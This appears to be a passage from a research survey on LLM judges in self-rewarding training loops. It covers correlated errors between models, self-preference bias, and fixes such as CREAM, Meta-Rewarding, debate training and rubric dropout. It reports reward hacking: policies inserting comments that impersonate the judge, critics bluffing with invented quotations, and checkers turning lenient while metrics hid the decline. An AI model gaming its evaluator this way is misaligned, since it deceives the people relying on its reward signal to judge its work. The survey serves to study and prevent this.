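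The bound is useful only if the judge can solve the task. In the coding experiment, Qwen3-1.7B chose among 16 of its own programs, and the share of chosen programs it accepted was 59 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. Writing its own solution first increased the gap to 64 points, because most of those solutions were wrong. Doing so helped the larger Qwen3-8B, but only reduced its gap from 38 points to 23. A judge that can't solve a problem will also reject correct answers to it, and the bound doesn't limit those rejections.

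The judge must also be able to tell whether two answers match. This is easy for numbers and harder for programs, but what counts as a match is not well defined for essays or advice. Debate is a different approach, in which a second model argues against an answer.

A third limit is that the experiment gave the judge a large advantage over the policy. They had the same weights, but the judge could solve 93% of the problems and the policy, with its reasoning switched off, only 21%. If the policy already reasons at full length, a copy of it has no such advantage. Having the copy solve the problem then means rewarding an answer for matching another answer from the same model. This is close to the voting rewards that strengthened whatever the starting model already preferred, right or wrong. The judge's weights therefore still matter, because a judge can solve a problem independently of the policy's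 answer and still tend to make the same mistakes.

### How often models make the same mistake

The false-positive rate of a judge that answers the question first is the probability that it answers wrongly, multiplied by the probability that its wrong answer is the same as the policy's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the second probability for pairs of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42% and 13%.

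Suppose a judge gets 30% of the questions that the policy got wrong wrong too. If it gives the same wrong answer as the policy on 60% of those, it will accept 18% of the policy's wrong answers, compared with 10% if it picked among the three wrong options at random. Free-form questions have more possible wrong answers, so the two models are less likely to give the same one. In the GSM8K experiment, the false-positive rate was 1.2%, and it would have been 7% if all the judge's errors had matched the policy's, which suggests that about one in six did.

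Using a judge from a different developer protects less against shared errors than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that:

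$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is how often the models agree, calculated from the probabilities they give each option, and c_exp is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right and always put all their probability on one option. Unrelated models would agree on 52% of questions, because both would be right on 49% and would share a wrong option on 3%. If these two agree on 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5.

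Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this similarity.

Judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. When nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 with accuracy held constant. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues point out that nobody has yet made a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

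They also found some evidence that difference helps in training. They trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, across 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. The larger model gained more on tasks where the two had been less alike. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. The smaller model labelled data rather than judging the larger model's answers, so this supports separate judges only indirectly.

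More recent judges also tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges' errors on pairs of answers where a reference label marks the preferred one. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the reference labels, since accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong label.

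The researchers convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here n is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. The three frontier judges provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten open-weight judges, made from five models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

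Model family did little to predict which judges made the same errors. The errors of frontier judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was much lower, at 0.07. But adding weaker judges for variety can reduce accuracy. A mixed panel of eleven provided much more independent evidence than the three frontier judges, yet its majority vote was less accurate (91.5% against 93.3%).

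*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) also provides direct evidence that a judge from another family is better at picking out right answers. In the study, 37 models solved problems from nine benchmarks and checked their own and one another's solutions. The gain from a checker was measured as the share of accepted answers that were right, minus the solver's accuracy. This gain was largest when the checker came from another family, smaller when it was a different model from the same family, and smallest when a model checked its own work. It also shrank as the solver's and checker's answers became more alike. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families.

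By the same measure, family made little difference in the GSM8K experiment. Before training, keeping only the answers that Qwen3-4B accepted would have raised accuracy from 21% to 28%. Llama would have raised it to 29% and the larger Qwen3-14B to 31%. After training, filtering with Qwen3-4B would have added about 1 point and filtering with Llama about 2. A checker's advantage on ordinary answers can therefore mostly disappear once a policy has trained on a judge's verdicts, even if the judge is a different model from the checker.

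### Self-preference

People who object to self-judging often cite self-preference. Most studies measure it by showing a judge its own answer alongside another model's, but in training, all the answers in a DPO pair or GRPO group normally come from the policy. A bonus applied equally to all of them would be as harmless as the uniform drift described earlier. Self-preference distorts training only if it favours some of the policy's answers over others, or if it leads the judge to accept more wrong ones.

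Measuring it is difficult, because a judge may choose its own wrong answer simply because the question is hard. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by swapping in another model's answer. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and replaced it with an answer from another model that was also worse than the reference. The self-preference that remains is

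$$\Delta(x) = s(x, o_{\text{own}}, o_{\text{ref}}) - s(x, o_{\text{other}}, o_{\text{ref}})$$

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the first answer over the reference on question x. Across 37,448 comparisons, which reproduced four earlier studies, ordinary error of this kind accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The rest was unevenly spread, as these examples show.

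| Judge | Test | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | General knowledge | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

Large models had the biggest excess, but these figures come from few questions, only 20 for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics and 50 in general knowledge. Having the judge reason before voting didn't reliably reduce the bias, and in Qwen models it often increased it. This fits the failure of the careful-judge prompt, which also asked for reasoning but didn't make the judge commit to an answer.

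Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found across 20 models that greater ability was not associated with less bias towards a judge's own answers, and was sometimes associated with more. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, they used pairs of answers that two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of 10. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer and subtracted a baseline that left out its own answers. Comparing the answers on one quality at a time, instead of overall, reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%.

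Objective criteria don't remove the bias either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether answers met criteria that a program could check. They divided each judge's false-positive rate on its own answers by its rate on answers from unrelated models. On instructions such as "no commas", 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On coding tests, most judges had a significant bias. GPT-5's ratio was 20, but it compares small numbers, because 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right. A majority vote of judges from five families reduced the bias without eliminating it.

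This form of self-preference matters most for training, because accepting more of the policy's wrong answers reduces the difference in reward between right and wrong answers in every group. It doesn't appear in every test, though. On medical criteria, two Llama judges were stricter with their own answers than with other models'. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that two judges from different families gave nearly identical scores under a detailed marking scheme, and the small differences went in opposite directions. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong tendency for frontier judges to favour their own families.

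Without objective criteria, the bias can be large. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank the eight anonymous answers to each question. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for one Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the judges ranked the same answers, the gap can't be explained by biased models writing better ones. The comparison doesn't show which judge is right, and the researchers have not yet finished checking the rankings against doctors' opinions.

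Judges from the same family also ranked the family's answers 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, but that average includes each model's ranking of its own answer. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) removed this overlap by never letting a judge see its own answers. In all four open-weight families they tested, support for a family's answers was higher among judges from that family than among other judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Controlling for human opinions of the answers made almost no difference. The effect was modest compared with that of answer order. Swapping the two answers changed the same judges' choice of winner in 55% of comparisons.

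Much of the family preference seems to reflect how predictable the text is to the judge. Judges gave each word in an answer from another model in their family about twice the probability they gave words in other families' answers. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that predictability causes the preference. If it does, the bias would matter even when every answer comes from the policy, because a judge from the same family would tend to favour the policy's most typical answers, as the reward in the shared-loop calculation did. None of these self-preference studies trained a policy, so the size of that effect is unknown.

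An experiment without any model-written text supports the same conclusion. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then score one another's choices. Each model's choices followed a recognisable pattern, but the wording of the elements was the same for every model. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges whose scores barely varied, judges favoured their own choices by an average of 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

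The bias returned when the prompt said who had made a selection. The judge scored a selection about 0.4 points higher when the prompt described it as the judge's own than when the prompt attributed it to another model, regardless of who had made it. In training, every answer would carry the same label, so most of this shift would cancel out under DPO or GRPO. But a judge that accepts or rejects answers by a threshold could accept more wrong ones.

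## Repairs for a shared loop

Using a second model as judge doesn't remove the errors that both models make. Several research groups have therefore kept one model as both generator and judge, and changed how training uses its judgements. Each repair targets a different failure.

### CREAM: less confidence in doubtful verdicts

When two answers are about equally good, the judge's choice between them is nearly random, but DPO treats it as certain. CREAM, a 2024 method by Wang, He and colleagues, targets this overconfidence. They reasoned that several outside judges would disagree about such pairs. A shared loop has no outside judges, so they used the previous round's model as a second judge.

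The judge in CREAM doesn't write out scores, because models with around 7 billion parameters do this badly. When the researchers tried it, performance began to fall in the first round. They used the implicit reward from DPO's formula instead, log π(y) − log π₀(y), where π₀ is the original model. A round has five steps:

1. The policy writes five answers to each prompt.
2. The current model and the previous round's model each rank the five answers by implicit reward.
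3. For each prompt, the researchers calculate Kendall's τ between the two rankings and convert it to (τ + 1)/2, the share of pairs that both models put in the same order. The average over all prompts is the consistency rate, C.
4. The current model's top and bottom answers become the preference pair.
5. Training gives the chosen order a weight of C and the reverse order a weight of 1 − C:

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w \succ y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l \succ y_w)$$

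Five answers make ten pairs. If the two models rank eight of them the same way, τ is 0.6 and (τ + 1)/2 is 0.8. Suppose C is also 0.8 for the whole round, and the pair is A over D from the train example. Let m be the bracketed term in the DPO formula, which grows as the policy moves towards A. Ordinary DPO pushes the policy towards A with strength 1 − σ(m), and CREAM does so with strength C − σ(m).

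| m | Push towards A, ordinary DPO | Push towards A, CREAM with C = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 |

Ordinary DPO keeps increasing m without limit. CREAM increases m only until σ(m) reaches 0.8 and decreases it if σ(m) goes higher, so the policy learns a moderate preference for A instead of near certainty.

C is a single number for the whole round, so a pair on which the two models disagree gets the same weight as one on which they agree. The method reduces confidence in all pairs equally, although the idea was to learn less from doubtful ones.

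The researchers compared CREAM with an ordinary shared loop and with an outside judge, the trained reward model InternLM2. This judge also had the correct labels for the test tasks' training questions, so it was closer to an answer key than most separate judges are. The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K and four multiple-choice tests, all of which have answer keys.

| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
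|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, ordinary loop | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| Llama 3, CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |
| Llama 3, outside judge | 80.24 | 83.09 | 82.12 | not run | not run | not run |
| Llama 2, ordinary loop | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 | not run | not run | not run |
| Llama 2, CREAM | 49.35 | 48.83 | 50.51 | not run | not run | not run |
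| Llama 2, outside judge | 49.35 | 58.86 | 59.35 | not run | not run | not run |

On Llama 3, CREAM prevented a drop of almost 12 points, and its policy scored higher after the second round than the one trained with the outside judge. Most of that lead came from GSM8K, where the policy trained with the outside judge fell from 80.82% to 76.04% in its second round. On the weaker Llama 2, CREAM mainly kept the policy from getting worse, and training with the outside judge produced a score almost 9 points higher.

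The judge may not be the only cause of the ordinary loop's decline. Repeated DPO can harm a policy even when the labels are good, and the run with the outside judge ended too early to show whether it would have declined too.

It is also unclear how much the measured value of C matters. With a value of C set by hand, Llama 3 reached 81.29% after two rounds, about 2 points less than with the measured value. But the hand-set values included 0.9, close to the 0.92 that the researchers measured between the models of the first two rounds. Part of the difference may therefore be noise, unless changing C between rounds helps. The results have no error bars.

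One of the paper's tables gives the first round an average C of 0.39, which the researchers call acceptable. But any value below 0.5 gives the reverse order more weight, so the first updates would have pushed the policy towards the answers it ranked lowest. Another table gives 0.73 for what appears to be the same stage.

CREAM's main weakness is that two successive versions of a model can agree on the same mistake. The later version was trained from the earlier one on the earlier one's labels, so their agreement is weak evidence that a label is right. C rose to 0.92 on Llama 3, but the judge never ranked more than about 70% of test pairs correctly. If both figures applied to the same pairs, the current judge would be wrong on at least 30% of them and the two versions would disagree on only 8%, so both would be wrong on at least 22%. High agreement also weakens the repair, because at a C of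 0.92 the training is close to ordinary DPO.

For one round, the researchers measured agreement with the outside judge instead of with the earlier model. This raised Llama 2's average from 48.83% to 50.16% and left Llama 3's almost unchanged. Zhou and colleagues train a model's two ways of judging to agree, which can also make both agree on a mistake.

### Meta-Rewarding: training the judge on its own judgements

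In Yuan and colleagues' loop, training rewards better answers but not better judging. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* that progress would therefore stall or turn into reward hacking. They gave the model a third job as a *meta-judge* that compares its own judgements.

They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained it on human-ranked answers so that it could judge, and ran four rounds of 5,000 prompts each:

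1. The policy writes seven answers to each prompt and scores every answer eleven times, out of 5.
2. The average scores determine a preference pair of answers, with a correction for length. Among the answers close to the top score, the shortest becomes the preferred one. Among those close to the bottom score, the longest becomes the rejected one.
3. For each prompt, the researchers take the answer whose eleven scores varied most.
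4. The model compares the judgements of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and picks the one that applies the scoring rules more accurately.
5. The researchers turn these wins into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. The judgements with the highest and lowest ratings become a preference pair of judgements.
6. DPO trains the model on both kinds of pair.

This takes a lot of computation. Each prompt needs 77 scores. Each answer has eleven judgements, which make 55 pairs, so comparing the pairs in both orders takes up to 110 more verdicts per answer. The researchers trained on judgements in the first two rounds but only on answers in the last two.

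The next table compares the method with an ordinary shared loop that also corrected for length. Win rates are from AlpacaEval 2 and are adjusted for length. Agreement is measured against human rankings of human-written answers.

| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, ordinary loop | 25.47% | 26.93% | 30.38% | 34.87% | 35.49% |
| Win rate, Meta-Rewarding | 25.47% | 27.85% | 32.66% | 35.45% | 39.44% |
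| Agreement, ordinary loop | 63.20% | 63.04% | 64.14% | 60.23% | 61.48% |
| Agreement, Meta-Rewarding | 63.20% | 57.73% | 66.64% | 63.35% | 62.96% |

Meta-Rewarding ended 4 points ahead of the ordinary loop, but it had led by less than 1 point after the third round. On Arena-Hard, its final score was 29.1% against 27.3%, a difference within the margin of error. Meta-Rewarding also used a stronger length correction than the ordinary loop from the second round on. This doesn't seem to explain the whole lead, since strengthening the correction in the ordinary loop's last round raised its win rate only to 35.83%.

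The judge's agreement with people rose in the second round and then fell back to where it had started. Wu and colleagues think this happened because the model's answers had become unlike the human-written ones in the test. On pairs of answers from the original Llama 3, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 51.48% to 57.44%. But that test had only 170 pairs, and Llama 3 had scored 55.95% before the researchers trained it to judge.

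The meta-judge had its own biases, which grew between rounds. When two judgements gave the same answer different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Each such choice produced a training pair that taught the judge to give higher scores. After two rounds, the average score for a fixed set of answers had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left less of the scale for distinguishing good answers from better ones. When two judgements gave the same score, the rate at which the meta-judge chose the first one shown rose from 48% to 88%.

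Few experiments have measured the same bias in successive rounds, so this one is worth comparing with the two-answer calculation. In log-odds, the preference for higher scores rose from 0.53 to 3.74, a factor of seven. The shared loop in that calculation took five rounds to increase its preference by about the same factor. Two measurements can't establish a rate of growth, and the higher score may sometimes have been the right one. Even so, asking the model to check its own judging created another step at which a bias could reinforce itself.

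The researchers also tried an outside judge for one round. Using Starling-RM-34B, a reward model about four times as large as the policy, gave a win rate of 24.63%, compared with 27.85% for Meta-Rewarding. The researchers suspect that Starling favoured long answers.

### Temporal Self-Rewarding: keeping good and bad answers apart

As a policy improves, its worst answers improve too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that this weakens the training signal even if the judge still ranks the answers correctly. For one pair, the DPO update is

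$$\beta\,(1-\sigma(m))\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the difference between the update that would make the preferred answer more likely and the update that would make the rejected answer more likely. If the two answers are nearly the same, these updates almost cancel. The researchers prove that the size of this term is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers.

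They measured the problem in an ordinary shared loop with Llama 3.1 8B. Over four rounds, the gap in quality between preferred and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of its original size, according to scores from GPT-4o-mini. Their repair takes the rejected answers from the past and the preferred ones from a model one step ahead:

1. The current model and the first model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all of them.
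2. The current model's best answer becomes the preferred one. The lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
4. The future model writes seven more answers, and the current model scores them. If the best of these beats the preferred answer, it takes its place.
5. DPO on the new pairs trains the current model, not the future one, and the result starts the next round.

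Each round uses two DPO runs instead of one, so the researchers compared two rounds of their method with four of the ordinary loop. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by GPT-4o. The last column is adjusted for answer length.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Final, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 5.96% | 10.99% | 15.71% | 17.08% | 19.69% | 19.92% |
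| Past rejected answers only | 5.96% | 11.61% | 19.69% | 27.20% | 29.06% | 25.73% |
| Past and future answers | 5.96% | 19.07% | 29.44% | not run | not run | 27.94% |

Most of the gain came from the old rejected answers. Four rounds without the future model gave almost the same unadjusted win rate as two rounds of the full method. The ordinary loop was still improving in its fourth round, so its training signal had weakened but not disappeared.

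Whether the method is more sample-efficient depends on whether one counts prompts or scored answers. It used half as many prompts as the ordinary loop, but it can need 21 scored answers per prompt in each round. If the ordinary loop scored seven answers per prompt, the full method needed up to 50% more scored answers in total.

Gains on tests with answer keys were smaller. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53.0% to 55.0% with the ordinary loop and to 56.3% with the repair. The benefit also varied greatly between models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the repair raised the final AlpacaEval win rate from 18.14% to 35.90%, but for Llama 3.1 70B only from 32.91% to 33.66%. According to the abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the repair also improved results in online reinforcement learning on mathematics.

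The repair leaves the judge's biases in place. If the judge favours long answers, a greater contrast between preferred and rejected answers more effectively teaches the policy to write long ones. When Wang, Wang and colleagues used an outside judge, AutoJ, its 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as self-judging, and its 13-billion-parameter version did better. The repair helped with all three judges, so its benefit isn't limited to shared loops. The researchers acknowledge that it would stop working if ordinary self-rewarding didn't improve the model at all.

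Using the first model's answers as the rejected ones is also risky. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, such pairs made traits grow when each cycle continued from the latest model, as it does in this method. The judge in this method must score the first model's answer lower, which could keep out some harmful traits, but not those the judge likes.

### RecurSE: a different format for the checker

RecurSE (2026) addresses the YES shortcut described earlier. The model being trained is a judge that writes YES or NO for each criterion, and a checker with the same weights sets the reward by scoring the judge's reasoning.

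In the version that failed, the checker also wrote YES or NO, this time on whether each verdict was correct, and the reward was the share of YESes. In the earlier equation, S = aU + bB + ε, this score can rise through the quality of the reasoning, U, or through the model's tendency to write YES, B. Ignoring noise, the change in the score is

$$\Delta S = a\,\Delta U + b\,\Delta B$$

The two prompts have almost the same layout, and both require YES or NO in the same place, so b is well above zero. If a greater tendency to write YES raised every score in a group equally, the group average would cancel it out. But the shortcut can start from a small difference within the group, such as a slightly higher score for attempts that contain more YESes. Training then favours those attempts, which also makes the checker more lenient.

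Liu and colleagues closed the shortcut by having the checker write a single number from 0 to 4. A greater tendency to write YES doesn't directly make a 4 more likely than a 2, so b becomes much smaller. The table shows how Qwen3.5-9B changed between steps 10 and 100, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Checker's format | Share of YES verdicts | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES or NO | 0.730 → 0.791 | 0.465 → 0.698 | 0.729 → 0.730 |
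| Number from 0 to 4 | 0.707 → 0.695 | 0.484 → 0.656 | 0.724 → 0.787 |

With the shared format, the reward rose by 0.233 but accuracy rose by only 0.001, so almost none of the increase in reward came from better judging. With the number, the reward rose less, but accuracy rose by 0.063.

The researchers don't claim that the new format reduces b to zero, and the format doesn't stop the checker from becoming lenient in other ways. Late in training, the checker gave scores of 3 or 4 to mediocre reasoning and sometimes justified them with made-up quotations. Accuracy on the hardest criteria kept rising, which hid this decline.

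| Measure | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the hardest criteria | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Accuracy on all criteria | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Accuracy on HealthBench | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Checker's score exactly right | 21.5% | 48.2% | 36.0% |

To decide when to stop, the researchers used the 100 prompts with human-verified labels to calculate

$$V = \frac{A + 2(1-e)}{3}$$

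Here A is the model's accuracy, and e is the checker's average error as a fraction of its 0-to-4 scale. The error counts twice because training depends on the difference between two scores, and both can be wrong. V peaked at step 130. Selecting the checkpoint by accuracy alone would have given step 180, where the model was on average 5.4 points below its best results on four outside tests, compared with 1.2 points at step 130. For a Gemma model, both rules gave the same step.

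The comparison with a separate checker is closer than the overall result suggests. The table shows results at the selected checkpoint and at the end of training. RubricBench tests choices between two answers, and the last row shows the correlation with human ratings of summaries.

| Test | Shared checker, updated every step | Frozen copy | Separate checker, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
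| Hardest criteria | 73.7 → 75.9 | 62.7 → 61.3 | 73.1 → 72.4 |
| HealthBench | 85.9 → 82.9 | 85.0 → 76.0 | 79.8 → 79.7 |
| RubricBench | 79.1 → 77.8 | 76.5 → 77.8 | 79.9 → 79.4 |
| Summaries | 0.441 → 0.345 | 0.442 → 0.454 | 0.471 → 0.459 |

The shared checker clearly outperformed the separate one on HealthBench, while the separate checker did slightly better on RubricBench and summaries. The separate checker's results also hardly declined by the end of training. It was three times as large, but the pattern suggests that a shared loop depends more on stopping training at the right time than a loop with a separate checker does.

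### How much each repair brings in from outside

All these methods start from a model that has already learned from human data. They differ in how much outside information, other than new prompts, they add once the loop is running.

| Repair | Outside information during the loop | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| CREAM | None; the second opinion comes from the previous round's model | Confidence in the labels |
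| Meta-Rewarding | None; the model judges its own judgements | The judge's habits |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding | None; the first model supplies many of the rejected answers | The contrast within pairs |
| RecurSE | Human-verified labels for 100 prompts | When training stops |
| URPO, Lu and colleagues' shared loop | Five preference datasets and about 119,000 problems with checkable answers | The rewards themselves |

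The methods in the first three rows cannot detect a mistake that the model makes in every version and every role. RecurSE's labels can show that the checker has become unreliable, but they give the model no information about which verdicts were wrong. URPO's data provides that information by affecting the rewards throughout training.

This order doesn't rank the methods by performance, since no experiment has compared all five on the same model. CREAM's results suggest that the value of outside information depends on the starting model. Llama 3 did slightly better after two rounds without an outside judge, while Llama 2 improved substantially only with one.

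## Repairs for a separate judge

A separate judge can fall behind the policy, and the policy can learn to exploit it. Some researchers respond by keeping the judge fixed and changing its inputs or which of its verdicts they use. Others retrain the judge during the run but keep its weights separate from the policy's.

A frozen judge still needs to be accurate. *RLVP* (2026) compares a live and a frozen copy of the policy as critic, on tasks where all the policy's attempts fail. The policy learned nothing from either critic, although a simple rule that assigned rewards in the same way worked in every run. The paper attributes the failure to the critic's false alarm rate of about 6%, which freezing does not reduce.

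### Training a critic against the policy

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, left the judge unchanged but trained an opponent to point out flaws in each answer. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve 67% of the experiment's competition-style mathematics problems by itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it, as might happen when a developer uses an old model to supervise its successor.

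The researchers compared four ways of training:

- **Answer only.** The policy writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
- **Answer and critique.** The policy, under a different prompt, also writes a critique of the solution. The judge reads both.
- **Answer, critique and rebuttal.** The policy then defends its solution before the judge decides.
- **Answer key.** A program checks the final answer. This gives a rough upper limit for the other three.

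The judge votes eight times on each solution. If six votes favour the solution, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The solver and critic share weights, so training improves both. Their reasoning is hidden from the judge, which sees only what they present.

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the agreement between the judge's verdicts and the answer key. They measure agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

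$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same counts for wrong answers. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a guessing judge has an MCC of about 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.61. If it later accepts 27 of the 30 wrong answers and still accepts 63 right ones, its MCC falls to 0, because it accepts 90% of both kinds. It would still be correct on 66 of the 100 answers, so accuracy would make the judge look better than it is.

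MCC could also fall because the policy's remaining mistakes became harder to spot. But in the answer-only run, the reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell, which suggests exploitation.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak | Judge's MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 72.6% | Fell | Fell steadily |
| Answer and critique | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak | Stayed stable for much longer |
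| Answer key | 77.3% | Levelled off | Not applicable |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The researchers consider the stable accuracy more important than the 2-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

In the answer-only run, the policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90% of answers by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the policy didn't learn to impersonate the judge, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

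The critic has to keep learning along with the solver. In preliminary runs, a frozen critic gave no better results than no critic. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions also failed, because the policy exploited that judge faster than it exploited the original one.

### When the critic misleads the judge

Debate also trains the critic to exploit the judge, because the critic gets more reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even if the solution is correct. The standard prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode it, and the critic went from conceding often early in training to conceding rarely by the end.

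Without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict it, but a short limit also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. That experiment used easier problems, most of which the starting policy could already solve.

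The quality of the judge still matters. In another test, the researchers switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its verdicts to under 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff, often by inventing quotations from the solution, and easily swayed the judge. Adding a rebuttal brought the policy's accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge and one critique. With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference.

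Kenton and colleagues also used an answer key to train a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic learned slowly, although the same model quickly learned to classify solutions itself. Critiquing is harder than classifying because the critic must also persuade a weaker judge, which sometimes keeps its verdict despite the critique.

All these problems had a definite final answer. If the judge can solve such problems, requiring it to commit to its own answer first may be a simpler repair. Debate doesn't require two answers to match, so it could in principle work for essays or advice, but the experiment didn't test those.

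### Hiding part of the scoring criteria

When a judge scores answers against written criteria, the policy may find a shortcut that meets one criterion and earn credit for it at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Qwen3 policies trained on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another model family, graded the policy's answers to separate test questions. The policy never trained on Claude's scores.

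In the ordinary medical run with an 8-billion-parameter policy, both judges' scores rose for about 240 steps. Claude's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while GPT-4o-mini's continued to rise, reaching 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. A constant difference in strictness would not explain this, because the two scores would then have moved together. Claude's errors could still have changed along with the policy, as a stronger model's did in the study of reasoning judges. But the answers also suggest exploitation, because late in training they were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists.

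Yang and colleagues reduced the exploitation by leaving a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. They scored all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares those answers with one another. The judge still checks the full list in one call, so the method needs no extra calls.

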